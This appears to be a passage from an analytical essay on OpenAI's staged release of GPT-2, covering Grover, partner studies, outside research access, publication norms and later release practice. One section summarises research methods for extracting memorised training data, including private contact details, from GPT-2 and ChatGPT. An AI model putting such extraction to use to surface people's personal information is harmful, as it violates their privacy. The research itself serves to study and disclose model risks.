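The last restriction would have ruined the project. OpenAI's demonstration used top-k sampling, which draws each word from a fixed number of the most likely ones, perhaps the top hundred. This avoids nonsense but makes the text unnaturally predictable, so another program can easily recognise it. The Washington team wanted to try sampling methods whose output is harder to detect, as a competent forger would. With OpenAI's demonstration, they could have tested their defences only against a forger who used the standard setting.

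The team built Grover instead. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced it as a model that can write a whole news article, including its headline, date and list of authors. Zellers then gave the weights of the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied, while OpenAI named four partners. His main argument for sharing them was that a model that writes fake news can, with further training, become the best detector of it.

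Zellers rejected a compromise in which researchers could probe a model without seeing its weights, because he thought it would either fail to stop abusers or hamper the people looking for defences. The GPT-2 demonstration did hamper his own team. But that does not show that every such system must fail, because OpenAI could have let the researchers choose the sampling method without sharing the weights.

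He was not fully confident in his own policy. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and he admitted that his team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way", which was similar to EFF's complaint about OpenAI. He suggested that researchers might publish a smaller model first and let reviewers vote on whether to release the larger one.

Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a text generator along with a detector should make the world safer, when giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make it more dangerous. Zellers agreed about the guns, but replied that if many people already had them, researchers would need some to study. Shevlane objects that this assumes studying a weapon reveals how to defend against it, which is not always true. Studying a gun closely may not make anyone safer from being shot. The assumption is more reasonable for text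 generators, because their output has statistical patterns that researchers can look for, though better models may not produce them.

Zellers's project also tested the claim of danger directly, and he concluded that neither Grover nor GPT-2 was good enough to do significant damage. News articles are long and require a lot of knowledge about the world, so a model has many chances to make mistakes. Propagandists also need text that stays on message, and he thought getting it from these models would still take extensive human labour. He was more worried about larger models, which he thought a serious adversary could afford to train because the biggest Grover had cost only $35,000.

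OpenAI drew a different lesson from the same project. In August it cited the finding that people could judge Grover's articles more plausible than human-written propaganda, and said that results like this made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. Both lessons can be true, because text can be convincing but awkward to produce in bulk. Still, the two groups accepted the same experiment and disagreed about how much it mattered, so access alone would not have settled whether to release GPT-2.

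### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell carried out the best-known of the partner studies. In the results OpenAI gave in August, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically chosen which ones the readers would see, to imitate a modern disinformation operation. The figure therefore overstates how convincing GPT-2 is when nobody selects its output, but it measures what a propagandist could achieve with the model, which is more relevant to judging the danger.

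The Cornell researchers also asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model. OpenAI published the average scores, out of 10, when it released the full model in November:

| Version | Parameters | Credibility | Gain over the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| Large | 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| Full | 1,558 million | 6.91 | 0.19 |

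Each version is roughly twice the size of the one before, but the second doubling increased believability less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because that model was only a little more believable than the large one, which anyone could already download.

The comparison with the large model was right for the November decision, because publishing the full model could add only what it did better. But OpenAI had itself released the large model in August. The full model's gain in credibility over the medium model, the best version of GPT-2 available before then, was 0.84. If a company increases the size of its public models in small enough steps, each model will add little to the one before, however large the total increase. To avoid this, the company would need to decide in advance what level of credibility is too high, and OpenAI named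 no such level.

To find out what an extremist group could do with GPT-2, the researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned it on writing from four positions, white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. Nobody could have learned this from the February demonstration or the published samples, because it requires further training. A model's danger depends partly on what people might fine-tune it to do, which a test of the original version alone is likely to miss.

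In August OpenAI had said that a finding from one of its partners might change its plan to release the full model within a few months. The Middlebury result seems like it could have been such a finding, but OpenAI went ahead. It had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing GPT-2, and Middlebury had shown only that extremists could. OpenAI also said it wanted to complete its plan and give other developers an example of a full staged release. The distinction between actual and possible misuse is defensible, but OpenAI had never explained what kind of finding would be enough to stop the release, so outsiders could not tell whether the partners' work was a real test or mainly a source of useful information.

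The partners also depended on OpenAI, the company whose claim they were examining. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on models like GPT-2 that people adapt to many tasks, warns that outside auditors may appear to fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets the model. There is no sign that OpenAI's partners softened their findings, and Middlebury's were unflattering. But a board could also have admitted people with questions OpenAI had not thought of, and such questions turned out to matter.

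### Memorised text: a risk that was not on the list

The most important later discovery about GPT-2's risks concerned privacy. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 could reproduce text it had memorised from the web pages in its training data, including people's names, addresses and telephone numbers. OpenAI's February 2019 list of misuses had covered only the use of the model to write new text.

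Many researchers had assumed that memorisation was not a serious problem for large models. A model that memorises its training data usually predicts that data much better than it predicts new text, and GPT-2's error was only about 10 per cent lower on the text it had trained on. But that figure is an average over millions of documents, and Carlini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had memorised a small number of passages, too few to noticeably change the average.

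To find them, they had the full model generate 200,000 passages in each of three ways. In the first, it started with no prompt. In the second, they made its first few words unusually random to vary the openings. In the third, they gave it the first 5 to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text they had collected from the web.

Carlini and colleagues then needed a way to pick out the memorised passages. A low perplexity, which means that GPT-2 predicts the text easily, is an obvious clue, but GPT-2 also gives a low perplexity to repetition, such as "I love you" over and over. They therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with other measures. One was how much zlib, a standard file-compression program, could shrink the passage. Zlib compresses repetitive text very efficiently, so if it can hardly compress a passage that GPT-2 predicts easily, the passage was probably in GPT-2's training data.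 Other comparisons used the small and medium versions of GPT-2, which have less capacity to memorise rare text.

The researchers combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, which gave 18 combinations. They took 100 passages from near the top of each ranking, 1,800 in all, and searched for them on the web. OpenAI then checked all 1,800 against WebText. About a third, 604, were memorised. The best combination, web prompts with zlib ranking, produced passages that were memorised 67 per cent of the time.

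Most of these passages were harmless, such as news headlines, software licences and error logs. But 46 contained the names of individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage gave a person's full name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers. The person had posted these details publicly as the contact for a software project, but GPT-2 repeated them in a different setting. The model had memorised some sequences that appeared in only one document, and larger versions memorised more than smaller ones.

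This is the best evidence for EFF's view that one organisation will overlook some of the risks of its own work. But it was not purely outside scrutiny, since two of the twelve authors were at OpenAI and the team needed OpenAI's help to confirm the results. A web search can show that a passage exists online, but only someone with WebText can check whether it was in the training data and how many documents contained it. Carlini and colleagues saw an advantage in OpenAI's refusal to publish the data, because they could not accidentally design a method that relied on knowing what was in it.

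The discovery also complicates the argument for releasing weights. Carlini and colleagues only needed to generate text and calculate the probability of a given passage, which OpenAI could have allowed through its own servers. Once the full weights were public, nobody could remove the personal details from every copy. Researchers with suitable access in the summer of 2019 might have found the problem while OpenAI could still do something about it, but the paper did not appear until December 2020, thirteen months after the full release. The staged release had given OpenAI time to look for risks, but nearly everyone who might have recognised this one still lacked access to the full model.

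*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT, a closed product, and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. The passages included paragraphs from novels, complete poems such as *The Raven*, and bibliographic details from hundreds of research papers. Outsiders can therefore test a company's model for some kinds of danger without its weights or the company's co-operation, provided that they can query it freely.

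### Bias and the workings of the model

In February, OpenAI had named biased language as one of its concerns. By November it had run its own tests of GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and published a summary with the model, but it acknowledged that the tests were not comprehensive. Outside researchers had begun testing before the full version was released. In 2019 Emily Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings such as "The woman worked as" and compared how respectfully it described people from different groups. This test needs only the model's output. Researchers who have the weights can also compare the exact probabilities of two sentences, but an owner could supply those probabilities without releasing the weights.

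Interpretability research, the study of how a network produces its answers, is much harder without access to the model itself. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues investigated how the smallest GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it usually does correctly with "Mary". Reading GPT-2's sentences could not have revealed how it does this, so the researchers altered the activity of individual parts of the network and watched how the answer changed. They found 26 components that mostly account for the answer. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer the model away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one.

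The table compares what the different kinds of work required.

| Work on GPT-2 | Weights | Output | OpenAI's help with WebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in completed sentences | Not needed | Enough | Not needed |
| Cornell's credibility ratings | Not needed | Enough | Not needed |
| Middlebury's propaganda models | Needed, unless the owner offers fine-tuning | Not enough | Not needed |
| Extracting memorised text | Not needed | Enough if the owner also supplies probabilities | Needed for confirmation and exact counts |
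| Tracing how the model completes a sentence | Needed | Not enough | Not needed |

The last row only partly supports the critics. Wang and colleagues needed the weights of only the small model, which OpenAI had published on the first day. Small models are easier to analyze, so the staged release still left interpretability researchers a good deal to study. But until the full model was released, they could not check whether it worked in the same way or had internal features that the small one lacked. Their findings also had little bearing on whether people would use GPT-2 for spam or propaganda, because interpretability research has mostly examined how models work.

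Researchers who have a model's weights can also more easily notice things by accident. In an informal note on OpenAI's access to GPT-3, the machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote that people with full access to a model play with it on a whim and "discover random unexpected things". He added that researchers using the model through the company's servers could not control the details of fine-tuning and that limits on use slowed them down. Krueger had spent only a few hours with GPT-3 and was not sure that he had everything right. But his point about casual experimentation is plausible, and a programme that approves each project in advance is particularly likely to miss unplanned discoveries.

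### Access to leading models since GPT-2

Outsiders' access to later models has depended mostly on who made them. Stanford CRFM's *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* compared the main developers in May 2022. Meta, the volunteer group EleutherAI and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI gave the general public API access, and Microsoft gave it to a restricted set of academics. Google and DeepMind had released only papers for their largest models, so outsiders who doubted their claims about the models' dangers had no output to test. Like EFF in 2019, Stanford CRFM thought it was a problem that each company was deciding on its own.

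*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reports that by October 2023 developers were restricting access to most of the leading models, for commercial reasons as well as from fear of misuse. The commercial reasons make outside scrutiny more important. A company that sells access to a model gains if people think the model is powerful and loses if they think it is unsafe, so its assessment is less impartial than OpenAI's was in 2019, when GPT-2 was not for sale.

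People outside the companies are better off in one way than they were in February 2019, because anyone can question most leading models as soon as they are on sale. They can look for biased answers, repeat Cornell's survey, or see how readily a model will write propaganda. In other ways they are worse off than researchers who have GPT-2. Carlini's method of ranking passages requires word probabilities, which Michaelov and colleagues found that the owners of closed models no longer provide, so nobody outside the company could apply the original method to a typical closed model. Interpretability researchers cannot examine such a model at all unless they work for its owner or have a special arrangement.

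Researchers without access to a closed model's weights can study open-weight models instead. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Researchers can fine-tune these models and examine their internals, as Middlebury and Wang did with GPT-2. Their findings may well apply to closed models built in similar ways, but they can't confirm this. A company's claims about danger also usually concern its strongest model, whose weights it seldom releases.

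Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have let government institutes in Britain and the United States test some of their closed models before release. These institutes have more staff and expertise than OpenAI's four partners had in 2019, and they do not rely on the companies for money. But like the partners, they need the developer's agreement to test a model. A university researcher with an awkward question still has to wait for the product to go on sale or ask the company for permission.

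## The norm of open publication and whether one exception weakened it

Critics thought OpenAI had broken a publication norm by withholding GPT-2's weights, though no conference rule required the company to publish them. Several worried less about GPT-2 than about what other companies would feel free to do with the next model.

### Norms, rules and habits

A publication norm is a field's shared expectation about what researchers publish, when and to whom. It differs from a rule, such as a conference's page limit, which somebody has the power to enforce. A researcher who posts code out of habit will keep doing so whatever her colleagues do, but people follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. A norm can therefore collapse if enough people see others ignore it without consequences.

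*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes a norm of openness that early leaders of machine learning deliberately created. Researchers expected one another to share advances so that others could evaluate them and the field could progress. Connor Leahy, the student who tried to rebuild GPT-2, told Shevlane that the default was "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

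People mocked OpenAI, and some suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". This reaction suggests that sharing the weights of language models, which had started as a habit, had begun to become a norm, since people are unlikely to mock an organization just for dropping a habit. The same was not true of sharing data. Google had published work based on its private collection of labelled images without any comparable outcry.

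### The prediction that others would follow

The EFF argued that one exception could do lasting damage. Private companies already have reasons to keep datasets and code to themselves, since these may contain proprietary information, but an open research culture rewards them socially for publishing. If a respected laboratory decides on its own to withhold its work, large companies "may start thinking this is an acceptable thing to do", and the reward for openness shrinks. The EFF feared that this would lead to fewer publications and something like an arms race between corporations. It thought AI was especially vulnerable because so much of the research already took place in a few private laboratories with the necessary data and computing power.

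Hugh Zhang made a similar prediction in The Gradient, but he expected other researchers to imitate OpenAI more than to act opportunistically. He argued that OpenAI's record of open-sourcing its work had inspired others to share theirs, so a reversal might inspire them to stop. He noted that no AI laboratory had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. Anima Anandkumar told the TWIML panel that she worried about the community moving to a "closed setting just because we suddenly feel there is a threat", VentureBeat reported.

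A laboratory that sincerely followed OpenAI's example would withhold a model it thought risky, explain why, and perhaps release it later, while a company that wanted an excuse would withhold whatever was commercially valuable and cite safety. Either would confirm the critics' prediction only if it withheld something it would otherwise have published, so secrecy that increased after February 2019 for unrelated reasons would not count.

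An exception for dangerous models is also hard to limit. Shevlane points out that AI research advances in small steps, spread over many papers, so there is rarely an obvious point where a model becomes risky. One researcher joked about GPT-2's narrow record on WikiText-103, tweeting that its perplexity was 0.8 lower than the previous best, "So it's dangerous now." OpenAI was worried about the quality of GPT-2's writing, which the joke leaves out. But if GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold, so was nearly every later large language model, because most of them wrote better.

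### OpenAI's argument for practising early

OpenAI wanted to change the norm. In its announcement, it predicted that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms in some areas, as biotechnology and computer security had done long before. It called its decision an experiment that it hoped would serve as a case study.

OpenAI's staff were franker with Shevlane. Cameron, a senior employee, said that OpenAI withheld the model partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". The staff had asked themselves what would happen if they took a stance and did "something different to the default". Robin, of the policy team, also spoke of "some symbolism". Another member of OpenAI, who had helped write the 2018 report on malicious use, said that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them.

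Cameron expected progress to keep accelerating. He argued that if researchers did not start changing their norms while it still seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready to change them in five years, when it would be very important. The same reasoning justifies fire drills, and it is sound up to a point, but people in a drill usually know that it is one. OpenAI presented GPT-2 both as a possible danger and as practice, which made it hard for outsiders to tell how seriously to take the warning.

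The timing depended partly on Google. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and his colleagues read it and concluded that others were about to start discussing the same ability without mentioning the risks, so they wanted to frame the discussion first. He also said they had expected a bad reception. Shevlane recorded these explanations between 2019 and 2021, after the reception had been bad, so hindsight may have influenced them. But the passage about a case study was in the announcement from the first day.

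In June 2019 Leahy wrote that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish his model unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark of OpenAI called him and explained how propagandists might use it, with examples from Russia's campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risk more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards release. Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, then persuaded him to withhold it. Buck did not think that publishing the model would do much direct harm, but he argued that laboratories would one day need time to make far more powerful systems safe, and that a norm of patience would help them get it.

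Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break such a norm. His model was much weaker than he had believed, so his decision made little difference to who could get a working copy of GPT-2. But it shows that an appeal to norms could persuade someone who had no employer to please and good reason to enjoy the attention.

OpenAI and its critics therefore both believed that one respected laboratory could change what other laboratories did, but they disagreed about whether the change would be good.

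### Attempts to agree on a new norm

In early March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner for researchers and managers, which Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish an invention that people might abuse. The inventions included a breakthrough in generating video and a program that finds security flaws in software. Each consisted of a paper, code, training data and a trained model.

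Many guests thought it easier to prevent harm when planning a project than after finishing it. They also doubted that a review could stop publication altogether, because another laboratory might publish similar work within months or years. A company would do better to ask how long it could delay publication and what people could do with the time. Several guests warned that news leaks might force a company to publish before it was ready.

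A short survey of 20 researchers afterwards, which Leibowicz and colleagues describe as unscientific, found no agreement on how open publication should be. One group still preferred openness in almost all cases, another thought that review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. They did agree that if the field restricted openness, it should standardise the norms instead of leaving each organisation to design its own. This was awkward for OpenAI, which had designed its own policy a few weeks earlier. Shevlane learned that one guest, a leader at a major company laboratory, left keen to explore adding a check for malicious uses to its internal paper review.

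Crootof proposed what a shared norm might include. OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, but Crootof wanted researchers to consider accidents too, as well as slow changes to political or economic structures, such as a weakening of nuclear deterrence. Researchers would ask who might suffer, how badly and for how long, and whether victims would learn that they had been harmed and by whom. They would also consider what the world loses when research stays unpublished. To encourage this, Crootof suggested using peer review, making research grants conditional on a thorough risk assessment, and holding companies liable for harm. Crootof left open whether the researchers, their employer, an independent board or a government should make the decision.

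Crootof also discussed EFF's worry that companies might use safety as an excuse, and called it the pretext problem. A company that keeps its weights private can still be open about its reasons and about what the model can do. Outsiders can then compare the stated danger with the commercial benefit, and criticise the company publicly if its reasons "don't pass the laugh test". Each such argument would make the norm clearer. This is a good answer where outsiders can judge the danger, but in 2019 most could not because they lacked the full model.

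The Partnership on AI continued the work and eventually published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper with six recommendations for responsible publication. The paper observed that biosecurity and computer security had established procedures for high-risk research, while AI researchers had had less time to develop theirs because the field had advanced so fast. Such recommendations become norms only when researchers expect one another to follow them.

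### The first test: other groups in 2019

By August 2019 OpenAI had concluded that co-ordination was "difficult, but possible". It had found even the conversations difficult, because people had to talk candidly about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach at another company. But several groups with models like GPT-2 had held back their largest versions.

Their reasons had little to do with agreeing that the model was dangerous. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that publishing a larger model first would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from GPT-2. AI21 said it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Rowan Zellers did not consider Grover a threat but was reluctant to "rub people the wrong way". Google's staff gave the Brown students free computing for their replication but asked them to release it quietly, to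 avoid headlines about Google handing out "dangerous compute".

Norms work through courtesy and fear of criticism, so this is some evidence that OpenAI had created one, at least for a few months. Cameron thought it had. He said that a new AI system had once brought only good publicity, but that OpenAI had publicized the risks enough to change "the press dynamics". However, a norm that rests on politeness is fragile, because one group that feels differently can break it.

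Salesforce released its CTRL model in September, and anyone could download the weights. Users could choose a subject or style by putting a code in front of the prompt. They could also put in an invented web address, whose date and section shaped the article that followed. Some researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists, and CTRL partly removed that obstacle.

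Salesforce's paper *CTRL* (2019) first defends releasing the model in the interests of science: "Openness and replicability are central aspects of the scientific ethos". It then argues that history shows self-imposed moratoriums are a poor way to govern technologies with many uses. In a blog post, Salesforce added that researchers needed access to such models to guard against their abuse. Salesforce's team did not contact OpenAI's policy staff before publishing.

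But Salesforce added precautions to the usual practice of open release. Before releasing CTRL, it had experts at the Partnership on AI review the plan, and the team worked through scenarios of how people might misuse the model. It published some of the questions it had discussed and a code of conduct, which it admitted had no legal force. It also asked users to write in and say how they were using CTRL, so that it could watch for problems.

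Shevlane treats Salesforce's release as a defection from OpenAI's policy, which is accurate as far as access is concerned. Solaiman and colleagues counted it as an early trial of the review process that OpenAI was helping the Partnership on AI to develop. That description also fits, because Salesforce felt that it needed a section on ethics, whereas Google had published BERT a year earlier without having to defend the decision. OpenAI had failed to get other groups to delay their releases, but it had some success in getting them to explain their decisions.

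### Models that companies quietly held back

Shevlane found that the three largest company laboratories, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each withheld code or model weights in 2019 or early 2020, citing risks. Facebook did not release the code of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, because people could have used it to cheat online. Google withheld the weights of a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on social media conversations, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, but did not publish its weights.

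Microsoft also released a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, but left out the small piece of code that turns the model's probabilities into replies. Substitutes were easy to find, and one of the researchers linked to some from the project's page. The omission could hardly have stopped anyone, but it let Microsoft avoid publishing a ready-to-run program that produced offensive replies.

These cases look like the imitation Zhang had predicted, but the link to GPT-2 is uncertain. Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers involved. It was Cameron who said that Microsoft withheld Turing-NLG because of the risks of generated text, and he worked for OpenAI and had an interest in it appearing influential. Microsoft also had its own bad experience to draw on, since Twitter users had taught its chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016 and the company had to withdraw it and apologise. Facebook's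 worry about poker would have made sense even if GPT-2 had never existed.

Companies could adopt the new caution more easily than universities. They review papers before publication, can forbid a release, and employ policy staff, lawyers and publicists to consider the possible consequences. Cameron was in touch with his counterparts at Microsoft. A doctoral student told Shevlane that a company can say to its researchers, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do", while nobody can say that to a whole academic field.

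A company can use internal review to block embarrassing papers as well as dangerous models, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, not to publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said that the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected that it wanted to suppress discussion of those risks. Gebru left the company.

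### Release practice from 2020 to 2026

The table gives the main turning points after the staged release of GPT-2.

| Date | Model and developer | What outsiders received | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | CTRL, Salesforce | Weights and code | Openness, replicability, research on defences |
| June 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | Detailed paper and API access | Revenue, the model's size, control of misuse |
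| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | Code, smaller models, and the largest on request | Access for researchers |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | Paid access and a report without size or data | Competition and safety |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Weights under a permissive licence | Wider access and a change of strategy |

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3. It published a long paper that gave the number of parameters and the mixture of training data, but it sold access through an API and never released the weights. In June 2020 it said it had chosen this approach because sales would pay for its research, the model was too large for most people to run, and it could cut off anyone who misused the service. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model, which let Microsoft build GPT-3 into its own products while everyone else had to use the API.

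The GPT-4 report of March 2023 went further. It described the model's performance at length, but OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training method or data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". EFF had worried that companies would publish less, as OpenAI did here.

By then other companies were becoming more open. *In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) noted the irony that Facebook's parent company, Meta, was offering an open alternative, OPT, to a closely guarded model from a company called OpenAI. Meta followed OPT with its Llama models. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also published weights that anyone could download.

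In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, someone asked Sam Altman on Reddit whether OpenAI would publish weights. Altman replied, in a comment Willison quotes, that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not their highest priority. OpenAI published gpt-oss about six months later.

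In late 2026 the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remain closed, but open-weight models are close behind. Cameron predicted in 2020 that within two years it would look "really, really odd" that researchers had ever released everything as open source. His prediction held for the leading American laboratories but not for the whole field, since other companies still publish the weights of strong models.

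### Open weights and openness about methods

Downloadable weights meet only part of what critics asked for in 2019. The critics also wanted the training data and code, and companies have disclosed little about either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about how their models are built, how they are used and what effects they have. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power.

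The fall in scores overstates how much companies' conduct changed. Stanford CRFM, which publishes the index, made several criteria stricter in 2025 and added new ones, so a company that disclosed as much as the year before could have lost points. It also scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. The 2024 edition had reported an improvement, so scores have not declined steadily. The index began in 2023 and does not cover the years just after GPT-2.

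Even so, Meta's score shows that a company can publish a model's weights and reveal little about how it made the model. The score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, although Meta had done more than any other large American company to make open weights common.

Stanford HAI also concluded that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, the leading developers no longer have a publication norm in the sense defined above. Each follows its own policy, with little penalty for secrecy or reward for openness. The researchers surveyed after the dinner in 2019 agreed that this was the wrong way to decide what to publish, though they agreed on almost nothing else.

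### Precedent, rivalry or safety

The leading laboratories became more closed after 2019, as the critics had predicted, but this does not prove that withholding GPT-2 was the cause. In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI set up a company that could pay returns to investors, and in July Microsoft invested a billion dollars. Either event could explain why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it.

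OpenAI's founders had also expected to become more secretive long before GPT-2. On 2 January 2016, weeks after OpenAI launched, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to colleagues that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, agreed, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported after OpenAI published the emails.

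Sutskever added in the 2016 email that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* took this to mean that the company's openness had mostly been a recruiting tactic. That is a fair reading of that remark, but Sutskever also gave a safety reason for ending the openness. He feared that publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

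The things a company withholds are a better guide to its motives than the reasons it gives. A spammer needs a working model and has little use for a description of how to train one, while a rival company needs the description more. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the working GPT-2 model but published its size, its design and a recipe for its dataset, which fits a worry about misuse. In 2023 it let anyone pay to use GPT-4 but withheld those details, which fits a worry about competitors.

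The test is not conclusive, because people who fear a race to build dangerous AI may want to keep training methods secret for safety. OpenAI also published a long account of GPT-4's risks with the report, as its Charter had promised and Crootof had recommended. But Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was a more important reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected safety to become as important.

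The clearest evidence of commercial motives is an email about open-source strategy that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. It became public through Musk v. Altman, in which Musk accuses his co-founder of betraying promises to keep OpenAI a non-profit (PBS, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). Altman proposed building a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and releasing it soon, "before Stability or someone else does" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Stability AI had just published an image generator that anyone could download. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similarly capable models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

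Keeping new companies from getting funding is a competitive aim, and Altman did not mention misuse in the quoted passage, though someone worried about safety might also want fewer groups to publish powerful models. He evidently thought that by then the public could safely have a model like GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private for more than two years and never released. He was also treating openness as something to use when it would hurt rivals. The 2022 email was one man's proposal, and OpenAI did not publish such a model until 2025. The email does not explain why the company withheld GPT-2, which it was not selling.

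Other companies had their own reasons for secrecy. DeepMind never published the weights of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, and companies could see without OpenAI's example that a model costing millions of dollars to train was worth protecting. The companies that later published weights also stood to gain, since a free model can attract users and weaken a competitor that charges for its own. Rivalry therefore explains both the open and the closed releases, while the 2019 precedent cannot explain the open ones.

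The precedent probably had its greatest effect between 2019 and early 2020, when groups with no product at stake waited for OpenAI, and large companies began to cite risk when they withheld models. It also gave companies a respectable public reason for a decision that many would have made anyway. EFF was right that companies would come to accept withholding. But if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full immediately, it would still have needed a way to pay for GPT-3, and selling access to a model is much easier when nobody can download it.

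## Whether researchers changed their minds

Companies can keep their models closed whether or not researchers approve, so the spread of closed models is poor evidence of what researchers think. A researcher who objected in 2019 may have since decided that OpenAI was right about GPT-2. She may still think GPT-2 was harmless but accept that some other model would be worth withholding. Or she may object as much as ever and use closed models every day because they are the best available. Any of these could make it look as if the field had come to agree with OpenAI, but using a closed model does not imply approval of keeping it closed.

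The day after the announcement, Howard called the response of academic language researchers "largely (but not exclusively) negative". He wrote that many of them thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to get attention. In August, MIT Technology Review described the first reaction as more evenly split between AI researchers who saw a smart precaution and those who saw a publicity stunt. The difference does not show a shift in opinion, because Howard was describing academics in one branch of the field, the magazine was describing AI researchers in general, and neither had polled anyone.

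### A survey in the middle of the staged release

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. (Baobao Zhang, the first author, is not the Hugh Zhang who had pleaded for GPT-2's release.) They emailed 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 of them, or 17 per cent, answered at least part of the survey. By then OpenAI had published every version of GPT-2 except the full one.

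One survey question was about "pre-publication review", defined as an institution having a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that had some chance of doing harm. The lead and senior authors would take part, the discussion would last at least an hour, and it could end in a real decision, such as not publishing parts of the research. Respondents had to weigh the time this would take researchers and say whether they agreed that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice" such review. Of 373 people, 20 per cent strongly agreed, 39 per cent somewhat agreed, 19 per cent somewhat disagreed, 14 per cent strongly disagreed and 6 per cent did not know.

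A majority therefore accepted that a discussion of possible harm should sometimes be able to stop part of a publication. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, but GPT-2 does not appear in the question. A respondent could want every laboratory to hold such a discussion and still think that OpenAI's should have ended in release.

The survey also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work, and asked each person about three of them, chosen at random. Answers ran from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A 3 meant sharing was encouraged, and a 4 meant sharing unless there is a very strong reason not to. The table gives the average answers.

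| Part of the research | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level description of the methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

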